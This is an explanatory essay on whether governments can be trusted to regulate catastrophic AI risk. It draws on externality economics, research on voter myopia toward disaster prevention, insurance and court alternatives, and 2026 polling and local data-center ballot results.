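# Can governments be relied on to regulate AI risk? Elections, industry influence and the judgment of officials

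## What would it mean to rely on governments to regulate AI risk?

Governments regulate a technology by setting binding rules on how people and companies may build, sell or use it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the hardest disputes over such rules concern frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many researchers and some of the companies' own executives think these models carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that AI causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Whether governments will restrict AI if that risk warrants it depends partly on politics, because the officials who would write the rules need votes and the companies that would have to obey them spend heavily on political influence.

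The standard economic case for regulation starts from an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction that causes it. A factory that dumps waste into a river saves money but pollutes the water of the towns downstream. A developer that releases a risky model is in a similar position, since it keeps much of the gain while most of the possible loss falls on people who neither own the company nor buy its product.

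Suppose, for example, that a release would earn the developer $2 billion and bring its customers another $1 billion of benefit, but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so on average the release leaves the world $2 billion worse off. But no court can collect more than the developer owns. If the developer owns $200 billion, its expected loss is $200 million against a gain of $2 billion, so it has a strong financial incentive to go ahead.

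Legal scholars call a firm "judgment-proof" when its assets are worth less than the harm it might have to pay for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats this as one of several distortions that can make companies careless. He adds that safety research costs a lot up front and rivals can copy the results, so each AI company has reason to do too little of it. He also notes that a company loses sales when its product injures customers, so it has a reason to be careful even without a lawsuit. That reason is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, who would be most of the victims in a catastrophe.

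*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that developers do not account for catastrophic risk when they decide to release and enlarge models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, says competition contributes to the problem, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

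The externality gives a reason to expect companies left alone to take too much risk, but how much too much depends on probabilities that nobody can measure directly. Executives would also suffer in a global catastrophe, which gives them some reason to be careful, though their share of the total loss would be tiny. AI brings benefits that its makers cannot charge for, and a rule that holds back a safe model harms the people who would have gained from it.

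The best available substitute is expert judgment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The threshold was lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, because a financial loss of $100 billion met it, and a single large hurricane can cause that much. The estimates are also expert opinion, with no track record behind them. The panel's answers about responsibility are more useful here. It judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and it assigned most of the responsibility to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues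 conclude that incentives are misaligned for governments as well as companies.

### Four conditions

Regulation counts as reliable here if governments adopt binding rules, not just guidance or pledges, in time to prevent the harm. The rules must also address the serious risks, even where lesser ones are easier to legislate about, and officials must enforce them.

Suppose a country's parliament requires every developer to test new models for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that has it. The law takes effect two years before such a model exists. But parliament leaves the checking to an office of six people who have no right to inspect a company's systems. A developer runs a weak version of the test, reports a pass and releases a model that can help someone build such a weapon. The law is binding, early and well aimed, which meets three of the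 four conditions, but without effective checks it leaves people hardly safer than before.

Reliability is a demanding standard because failing one condition can undo success on the others. A government with a 70 percent chance of meeting each condition would meet all four only 24 percent of the time if the chances were independent. In practice, they affect one another. Strong public pressure probably improves a government's chances of meeting every condition, while acting quickly and targeting rules well can conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that major laws usually take years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Some governments, for example, use a threshold for the computing power spent on training to decide which models to regulate. Developers can now also make a model more capable by using more computing power when it runs, which the threshold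 does not count.

### Who "the government" is

Several groups of people would have to meet these conditions, and they hold their jobs on different terms.

| Who | Do they face voters? | Who can remove them between elections? | What binding rules can they make? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | Yes, every two years (House) or six (Senate) | Their own chamber, by a two-thirds vote | Federal statutes, subject to the president's veto |
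| US president | Yes, with a limit of two elected terms | Congress, by impeachment and conviction | Orders that bind federal agencies; the president also signs or vetoes statutes |
| Heads and staff of US agencies | No | The president, for most agency heads; superiors, under civil-service rules, for most staff | Regulations, within powers that Congress has granted |
| US state legislators and governors | Yes, in their own state | The legislature, and in some states voters through a recall | State statutes, unless federal law overrides them |
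| European Commission | No; national leaders nominate its members and the European Parliament votes on them | The European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission | Detailed rules under EU laws; it proposes those laws and enforces some of them |

Heads of government elsewhere can be less secure than an American president. A British prime minister, for instance, can lose office at any time if their party or the House of Commons withdraws its support.

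The elected president has recently gained more control over the heads of American agencies. From 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of independent commissions from dismissal without cause. These commissions include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can issue binding regulations, decide cases itself and sue companies in federal court. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), advised Congress that the president can now probably do the same to members of dozens of similar commissions. The Court excluded the Federal Reserve from its ruling and did not settle whether ordinary civil servants keep their job protection.

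Chief Justice Roberts presented the decision as a gain for democracy, writing that only officials whom the president can remove remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, called the decision "grievously wrong". The decision could strengthen or weaken AI regulation, because an agency's firmness now depends more on one elected person. A president can replace a reluctant commissioner to get strict enforcement, or an eager one to prevent it.

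### Five terms, and a town with restaurants

A few terms from political science help in describing how these people behave. A town that inspects its restaurants can illustrate each of them.

Electoral accountability is the power of voters to reward or punish officeholders at the next election. For example, if a mayor cuts kitchen inspections and guests at a wedding then fall ill, the town can vote the mayor out. Salience is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice, which is separate from the voter's opinion about it. Nearly everyone in town may want clean kitchens but still choose a mayor based on property taxes, in which case a candidate loses few votes by ignoring the kitchens.

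*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. If restaurant owners persuade the council to announce every inspection a week ahead, and food poisoning rises, that is capture. It would not be capture if the council made the same change on its own to save on overtime, because industry would have had no influence, or if the owners talked the council out of a useless form, because the public would not be harmed. Industry influence on AI policy is likewise not always capture, since officials need technical knowledge that the companies hold. It is also hard to say what the public interest in AI is, and the paper's 17 interviews with policy experts produced 14 different goals for regulation.

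A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which one actor or a minority can stop a measure. For example, the town's new hygiene code must pass through a committee whose chair can keep it off the agenda permanently. The U.S. president's veto is another veto point. Justice Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter* that Congress might need a veto-proof supermajority to take power back from the agencies, because a president would probably veto the attempt.

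Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The equivalent for the town is a single state food code that overrides the town's own stricter rule on refrigeration. Diners benefit if the code is strong enough to raise standards in every town, but a weak code can remove the only serious rule in force.

### The alternatives to government

A government that falls short of the four conditions may still do better than anyone else would. The economist Harold Demsetz warned in 1969 against judging a real institution by comparison with an ideal one, which he called the "nirvana" approach. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this warning to new technology laws. He argues that their supporters compare an imperfect present with a statute that no real legislature would write and no real agency would apply evenhandedly. The warning is sound, and it applies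 equally to whatever would take the government's place.

The most developed alternative is for companies to restrain themselves. Several developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence so far on how well these frameworks work. Nobody carries out standardized external audits of them, and a study of earlier voluntary pledges found that companies had kept them unevenly. A company can also rewrite its own commitments, and it will feel the most pressure to do so when a competitor is about to overtake it.

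Dickinson would rather rely on the courts. Judges can apply old, general rules about negligence or fraud to new machines case by case, so legislators don't have to predict how the technology will develop. This approach is attractive for ordinary harms but looks weak for catastrophes, because a lawsuit normally comes after the injury, the company may be unable to pay the damages, and victims may struggle to trace the harm to one design choice or to one of the several firms involved. The threat of a suit can still deter a company, but only up to the value of what it could lose.

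Insurers have an incentive to prevent harm that the others lack, because they pay when things go wrong. They can inspect a client, charge more for bad practice or refuse cover. But insurance also makes clients less careful, because someone else bears the loss (economists call this moral hazard). It therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's supervision outweighs that effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks supervision could help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders. He favors a specialized insurer that covers a few large developers for catastrophic losses and is ideally owned jointly by them. He does not expect one to appear unless governments make such insurance compulsory.

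Insurers are currently moving away from covering AI damage. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), cites a press report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. OpenAI is reportedly insured for up to about $300 million, or 0.3 percent of the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues set as their financial threshold for catastrophe. CSIS also acknowledges that insurers do not answer to voters and need not consider any interest beyond their own losses.

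Private auditors could check a developer's claims without selling it insurance. But the company being audited usually pays the auditor, so an auditor known for harshness may struggle to find clients. CSIS therefore wants governments to license independent verifiers.

These alternatives depend on government more than their supporters sometimes admit. Courts are part of the state, and Trout's insurer needs a mandate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that an insurance market for autonomous AI systems cannot form until regulators enforce standard incident reports and auditable records. Of the four, only company self-restraint does not need public authority, and it is also the most exposed to competition.

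### Two positions

People who would rely on governments point out that AI puts whole populations at risk, including people who never use it, and that an elected government answers to all of its population while a company answers to its owners. A government can also bind every firm in its territory at once. A developer might be willing to spend three more months on testing if its rivals did the same, and a law can require that of all of them, while the developer can only commit itself. Governments can also demand records, impose fines and shut a project down. This position is weaker when the risk crosses borders. A model that an American company trains could kill people in Lagos who have no vote in American elections, and future generations have no vote anywhere. A national law also doesn't bind foreign rivals, so a government that fears falling behind may hesitate to require more testing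 for the same reason a company hesitates to do it.

Skeptics doubt that officials act for everyone at risk. They argue that politicians follow votes, campaign money and national rivalry, that agency staff look after their careers, and that the resulting rules can be worse than none. Dickinson gives the example of California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators hurried it through to head off a ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer, and they relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened its requirements. Large companies could absorb the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Dickinson grants that the law still meaningfully expanded users' rights, which weakens the example. Skeptics also disagree about how regulation is likely to go wrong. Dickinson worries mostly about premature laws and overcautious regulators, which would be a reason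 for legislators to do less. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared instead that industry influence would leave AI with weak rules or none, which would be a reason to protect legislators from the companies so that they could do more.

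## Do elections discourage politicians from preventing disasters?

Skeptics complain that politicians follow votes, which would matter little if voters rewarded prevention. Elections do give officeholders one reason to prevent disasters, because voters may throw out a government that let one happen. But that reason can be weak, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a state has a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic flood each year, and a stronger levee would halve it. Over a governor's four-year term, the levee would cut the chance of a flood from about 7.8 percent to 3.9 percent. If a flood would reduce the governor's support at the next election by 20 points, the levee would save the governor about 0.8 points on average. If the tax that pays for it would reduce support by 1 point, a governor who cares only about re-election would not build the levee.

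The state may lose a great deal by that decision. If a flood would do $100 billion of damage, a levee that cuts the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent saves $1 billion a year on average, so a levee that costs $5 billion pays for itself in five years. The governor's electoral calculation leaves out these savings and covers only the period up to the next election. Over 40 years the levee cuts the chance of at least one flood from about 55 percent to 33 percent, but most of that benefit comes under later governors.

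The 20-point penalty is an assumption, and the real one may be smaller. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) recounts the political scientists Achen and Bartels's finding that voters punish governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks. Achen and Bartels took this as a sign that voters assign blame badly. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) disputes that reading. A disaster can give voters new information about an incumbent, so rational voters may change their minds about a governor who did nothing to cause the flood. The new information can also be favorable. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) cites several studies in which voters rewarded incumbents for securing relief money, declaring an emergency promptly and leading visibly in the crisis. A governor who expects to handle a flood well has less to fear from one, so prevention is worth less than 0.8 points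 to that governor.

In the example, the governor also gets no credit for building the levee, and such credit is hard to earn in practice. People blame the captain of the *Titanic* for hitting the iceberg, but Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) asks how much credit he would have received for steering around it. The same post describes a critic who called the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer exaggerated. The disaster didn't happen partly because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

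### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Researchers can use election returns to test whether voters reward prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) collected the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly every county. They matched these results with each county's disaster damage and with federal disaster spending there over the three years before each election. They counted spending such as payments to farmers for ruined crops as relief, and spending such as flood control and firefighter training as preparedness.

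The study in effect compares each county with itself over time, after removing nationwide changes in each year. A county that always votes Republican, or that floods every spring, therefore does not distort the result. The study also controls for the county's previous vote for the president's party, because counties received about 1.8 percent more relief money for each extra percentage point of past support.

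Voters rewarded relief spending: a rise from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party in the county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Preparedness spending was so small that few voters could have noticed it. Excluding a firefighting grant program whose money went mostly to preparing for terrorism, it never exceeded $1.59 per person before any of the five elections. But Healy and Malhotra also checked whether voters responded once the spending in a county was large, and found no sign that they did.

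They then estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending only $670 million over two cycles, so each extra dollar saved about $7.37. Adding the savings from later cycles, after allowing for interest and wear on the levees, brought the total to about $15. The estimate is rough, since its standard error allows for savings of about $1.60 to $13 in the first cycle alone. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project might do less good if governments had already picked the most urgent ones. Still, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief over this period and $195 million on preparedness, and it is hard to believe that this was close to the best split.

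Healy and Malhotra call voters "myopic" in a narrower sense than usual. Voters did not respond more strongly to money spent in the last year before an election than to money spent over three years. They also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, even though they could easily have credited the right president. The kind of spending made a larger difference. The estimates below show how much the vote share of the president's party changes when each kind of spending rises from $1 to $10 per person, with a 95 percent margin of error.

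| | Paid directly to individuals | Spent on shared projects |
|---|---|---|
| Relief after a disaster | +0.9 points (± 0.4) | −0.1 points (± 0.5) |
| Preparedness before a disaster | −0.2 points (± 1.7) | −0.2 points (± 0.3) |

Voters also did not detectably reward relief spent on shared projects such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the estimate of how voters responded to that money has a wide margin of error. We therefore can't tell from the election results whether voters dislike paying in advance or simply reward governments that send them checks. The second explanation is no more encouraging for AI regulation, because voters don't receive checks when a rule makes a catastrophe less likely.

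### When rational voters punish prevention

Voters may fail to reward preparedness because they aren't paying attention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which voters discourage it even though they reason correctly. The model covers policies that cost money now and bring benefits over many years, and voters have to guess at politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for the public, but they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

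Voters can behave this way because they suspect the money will be misused. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, group Gailmard and Patty's model with research in which voters expect officials to spend prevention funds corruptly or wastefully. A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why such suspicion can be reasonable.

Suppose 80 of every 100 governors are honest and the other 20 use public works to enrich their friends. Honest governors start a large levee program only when the state needs one, which happens in 30 percent of terms. Crooked governors start one in 90 percent of terms because it gives them contracts to hand out. Out of 100 governors, 24 honest ones and 18 crooked ones will start a program. A voter who sees a program but can't judge whether the state needs it should put the chance that the governor is crooked at 18 in 42,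 or 43 percent. The chance is only 20 percent for an unknown challenger, so the voter has good reason to vote for the challenger.

Honest governors who foresee this will build less. If they start programs in only 10 percent of terms, there are 8 honest builders and still 18 crooked ones, so a governor who starts a program now has a 69 percent chance of being crooked. The state ends up with too few levees even though every voter knows levees are useful.

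Distrust of politicians is a different problem from short-sightedness. A good explanation of the benefits of prevention might persuade a voter who gives too little weight to a flood ten years away. But published contracts and independent audits would do more than another report on flood risk to persuade a voter who already accepts those benefits and doubts the governor.

Voters can also discourage an incumbent from acting on information that they don't have. *To Act or not to Act?* models an incumbent who loses office if a disaster strikes, but whom voters may also punish for precautions that look wasteful afterwards. A competent incumbent acts on her private knowledge of the threat when voters judge only by results, but ignores it when more sophisticated voters treat her choice of policy as evidence of her competence. This result is relevant to AI because officials may see test results or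 intelligence that the public cannot.

These models show that such outcomes are possible, but evidence is needed to tell how common they are. Gilens and colleagues asked Americans how good a reason the risk of misspent funds was for preferring relief to prevention. Respondents rated it between "fair" and "good", below several other arguments for relief. This is evidence against the idea that fear of corruption dominates opinion on the subject, but it is weaker evidence about how people would judge a particular governor who had just awarded a contract.

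### What people tell pollsters

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters are unwilling to pay for protection before a disaster. Gilens and colleagues object that county election returns cannot show this because they don't measure what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent said the government should put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent said the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters, Republicans and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

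The researchers tested in several ways whether these answers were more than politeness toward a sensible-sounding idea. Before the survey mentioned prevention, they asked what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30 percent of respondents brought up prevention, while 33 percent brought up relief. They also presented arguments for both sides. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.80 after people had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 after they had also read the opposing ones. In the equivalent test for relief, support for putting relief first fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

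The closest test of the incentive politicians face is an experiment in which each respondent rated four versions of a governor seeking re-election: one who had increased spending on prevention, one who had not, one who had increased spending on relief, and one who had not. Respondents read that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for each increase. More spending helped the governor in both cases, but the gain from prevention was 3.3 times as large. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention and by 1.5 points with relief. These results suggest that the governor in the levee example would gain votes by building the levee and advertising it.

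Earlier work points in the same direction, but less strongly than Gilens and colleagues suggest. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (2021), Bechtel and Mannino asked a national sample to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. More than 60 percent also supported spending between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage in a flood. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain why many people oppose preparedness, whereas Gilens and colleagues see mass support in the same numbers, because 48 percent is far above the share that the government actually spends. But people with no strong view would also be likely to split the money about evenly.

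In *Legislators Do Not Harness Voter Support for Disaster Preparedness* (2022), Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told respondents what their state spent on preparedness and relief, what the average state spent and how much damage disasters had done. Respondents wanted about six times as much spending on both. This shows strong support for disaster spending in general, but it is little evidence of whether people would choose preparedness or relief if they could not have both.

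State legislators in that study believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness, and they gave more weight to constituents' support for relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the study, says legislators could improve their chances of re-election by acting on the unused support for preparedness. Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, also thinks that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

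### Surveys against election returns

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because people can want prevention and still vote in ways that give politicians no reason to provide it. In the survey experiment, everyone knew what the governor had spent on prevention and little else about the governor. In a real election, few voters know the figure, and they also weigh the economy, the candidates' parties and everything else in the news. Gilens and colleagues accept that their result holds when prevention and relief are "equally observable and salient". They rarely are, because journalists cover rescues but seldom cover levee maintenance.

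Election returns deserve more weight than surveys in judging what politicians gain from prevention, because politicians win or lose office by votes. The surveys are better evidence of what voters would do if someone told them about prevention. Even if legislators misjudge what their constituents want, they may still be right about what wins elections, at least as long as nobody publicizes prevention.

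To check whether people act on their survey answers, Gilens and colleagues looked at state ballot measures on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 9 of the 11 measures (82 percent) that state legislatures referred to them at general elections, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums over a similar period. This difference isn't meaningful with only 11 cases, since one more defeat would have lowered the approval rate for prevention to 73 percent. The results do show that voters will approve real, costly projects. But in a referendum, voters decide on one policy separately from their other concerns, and no politician's job depends on the result. A voter can approve a levee bond and, on the same ballot, re-elect a governor who neglected levees for years.

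California's flood-control measure of 2006, Proposition 1E, shows how a disaster can create support for prevention and how hard it is to get that support without one. Experts had called the Central Valley's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The measure then passed with 64 percent of the vote, including majorities in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which most of the money would not directly benefit. A poll about two weeks before the vote had put support at 60 percent among those with an opinion, so people voted much as they had told pollsters they would.

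Such attention fades. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The first question allowed two answers and the second only one, which exaggerates the fall, but a drop that large probably reflects a real change. Gilens and colleagues found a smaller decline as the Covid-19 pandemic receded. Between 2021 and 2023, support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points and support for more relief by 3.0 points, although most people still ranked prevention first.

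Politicians can sometimes make prevention visible without a disaster. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each for a program called Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders in the planning. Healy and Malhotra found that between the 1996 and 2000 elections, under a Democratic president, the Democratic vote share changed by 1.9 percentage points more in the party's favor there than in other counties. The agency had not chosen the communities at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. If the program did cause it, a small, well-publicized effort won votes, while much larger spending on flood control had not.

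Publicity can also influence officials directly. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment by Mullin and Hansen (2022), who told a random selection of local elected officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that would require a substantial tax increase. The evidence as a whole suggests that elections discourage prevention mainly when voters don't see it, and that publicizing it weakens this effect.

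### From floods to AI

Like a levee, protection from catastrophic AI risk is a shared benefit whose success is hard to see. If a law makes a developer hold back a dangerous model and nothing happens, opponents can claim that nothing would have happened anyway. But AI risk differs from flooding in several ways that change the incentive, and some of them make it stronger.

Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of disaster preparedness because storms and floods had done measurable damage in thousands of places. AI has no record of past catastrophes, so nobody can calculate a similar return for AI rules, and a politician who proposes them can offer only contested forecasts. There has also been no AI disaster like Katrina to make the danger vivid.

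People can also underestimate a risk because nothing has gone wrong yet. Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *The Problem of Prevention* that this can happen when people understand a risk poorly, leading them to take too little care. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, there is about a 67 percent chance of going 20 years without one. People who have seen many powerful AI models released without catastrophe have learned something about the risk, but less than they may think, especially if the next models are more capable.

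Disagreement over the size of a risk can also weaken demand for preventive policy, by as much as 40 percent according to *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes*, a theoretical paper on economic disasters. Most of that reduction comes from people buying private insurance instead of supporting public action. This applies only weakly to AI, because insurers are withdrawing cover for AI damage and none could pay out after a global catastrophe. The paper also finds that costly policies may pass only after a disaster. That is more worrying for AI, because the first disaster could be too large to learn from.

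Taxpayers pay for levees, whereas the cost of AI rules falls mostly on a few companies. In the levee example, the governor held back because the tax would lose 1 point of support and the levee would gain only 0.8. A law that makes developers test their models costs the treasury little, and if voters barely notice its cost, even a small electoral gain is enough to make passing it worthwhile for a politician. Such a law also gives officials few contracts to hand to friends, so voters have less reason for the suspicion that Gilens and colleagues associate with Gailmard and Patty's model. Voters could still suspect officials of writing the rules to favor a particular company.

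However, a company that stands to lose billions has a much stronger reason to fight a rule than any single taxpayer has to fight a levee. It can warn voters of lost jobs or defeat by China, and so make the rule a visible political risk, which it was not before. Many voters may believe these warnings. In an experiment described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *Preferences for Prevention* (2023), people assumed that expensive problems have expensive solutions. Someone who hears that AI could kill billions of people may likewise assume that preventing it would wreck the economy, even if the proposed rule requires only a few months of testing.

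Timing may favor action on AI. A levee protects people for decades after the governor who built it has left office, but many of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues see a substantial chance of serious AI harm by 2030, within the next presidential term. If they are right, a president who acts early could still be in office when the precautions matter. A politician who doubts the forecasts will give that benefit less weight, and a president in a second term faces no further election.

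AI differs most from other risks in that its worst case would leave nobody to hold an election. Suppose that half of the danger in the levee example came from a flood large enough to end the state. The governor would then lose votes only in the other half of cases, so the electoral value of the levee would fall from about 0.8 points to 0.4, even though the levee would now protect far more. If all of the danger came from such a flood, the fear of losing votes after a disaster would give the governor no reason to build the levee. A politician guided only by that fear would do more to prevent an AI-assisted attack on a city's water supply than to prevent human extinction. Officials have other reasons to prevent extinction, including their own lives and their children's. But elections can add to those reasons only if voters reward precautions before a disaster. Americans tell pollsters that they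 would do this for floods and epidemics, but the county returns show that they didn't.

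## Do voters want AI restricted, and does it change their votes?

Americans also tell pollsters that they want the government to restrict AI. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on October 9–13, 2026. Two-thirds said the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22 percent said it is doing about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Eighty percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said the government is not doing enough.

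In a September survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent of adults called the pace of AI development "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In the same survey, eight in ten said they want the government to make human control of AI a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

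Opinion of AI was already negative before 2026. In a Fox News poll of 1,005 voters on November 14–17, 2025, 37 percent thought AI was good for society (*How do voters feel about AI?*). ABC's figure eleven months later was 42 percent, but ABC polled all adults, not only voters. Between those two polls, NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 2026, and 57 percent said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34 percent said the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). In NBC's exit poll at the November midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI will harm society more than it helps, NDTV Profit reports.

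These questions did not mention the downsides of regulation. Respondents could endorse human control of AI without giving anything up, and hardly anyone would tell a pollster it is unimportant. They did rate other goals lower. Only about half thought it highly important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer thought the same about competing with China. The argument that rules would help China may also be less persuasive to voters than it looks. Republicans used it in the 2026 campaign, but it "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it, according to Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist quoted in Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

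### A majority that decides few votes

A large majority puts little pressure on politicians if few of its members vote on the issue. Suppose 70 percent of a state's voters want strict AI rules and 30 percent oppose them. One Senate candidate promises such rules and the other promises to block them. Two percent of the supporters would choose a candidate on this issue alone, compared with 5 percent of the opponents, some of whom work in the industry or own shares in it. The promise of strict rules then attracts 1.4 percent of the electorate and repels 1.5 percent, a small net loss. If 10 percent of the supporters voted on the issue, the promise would attract 7 percent and still repel only 1.5 percent, which could decide a close race.

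Few people choose AI when pollsters make them pick a single issue. In an NBC News poll of October 2026, 3 percent said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports the same percentage from a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters, in which data centers ranked 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for that survey and may have preferred a low number, but NBC had no such interest.

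The Republican polling firm Cygnal got a lower figure after the election. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI ranked last among the options for what drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

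The figure is much higher in NBC's exit poll, where 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" (23 percent) or "major" (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress. But voters could rate as many issues this way as they liked, and Lundry reports that 90 percent did so for government corruption, 89 percent for the cost of living, 74 percent for the war in Iran and 73 percent for immigration enforcement. The exit poll also asked voters to choose the country's most important problem, but AI was not among the six options, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*. The economy led with 39 percent, followed by the state of democracy with 33 percent.

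It is also unclear how much of the 56 percent concerns AI itself. Lundry describes the item as "AI and data centers", while Reason describes it as "AI data centers", which would make the question only about data centers.

An experiment in TrueDot's survey shows how much the wording matters. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent reported an influence. Even 33 percent probably overstates how many votes changed, because many of these people would have chosen the same candidate anyway.

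Voters who want AI regulated also have no obvious party to turn to. In the October ABC survey, 26 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19 percent trusted the Republicans more and 49 percent trusted neither. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports a split of 51 to 46 percent in the Democrats' favor in April, but the ABC result suggests that many of those choices were halfhearted. People who distrust both parties can still vote out an incumbent who neglects AI, but they have less reason to expect better from the replacement.

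### Local votes on data centers

Voters were far more decisive about data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Sources differ on the count, but the industry lost almost every vote. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted on November 3 to restrict data centers. That figure probably counts ballot measures rather than cities, since Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* says 43 of 44 initiatives passed, and townships and a county also voted. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 40 restrictive results out of 41, and Lundry, who runs his own tracker, counts 46 out of 47.

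The restrictive side won a median of about 77 percent of the vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four rezonings for a data center, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. The 47 measures drew only about 260,000 votes in total, and the towns were not a random sample, because a measure often reached the ballot only after angry residents had gathered signatures. But the results are consistent with national opinion. In NBC's exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their own community.

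As with the levee bonds, low salience did not hold these measures back, because people voted on them separately from other issues. But the results are much weaker evidence about AI policy. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. People who feared AI itself would have little reason to care where the data centers were.

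The measures also do little directly to reduce catastrophic risk. Many cap a facility's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause construction for a period such as 180 days. They don't require developers to test models before releasing them, and a company that one town refuses can build in another. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power could slow AI development, which might give regulators more time, but companies would still decide how carefully to use the computers they had.

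### Which worries would lead to rules on catastrophe?

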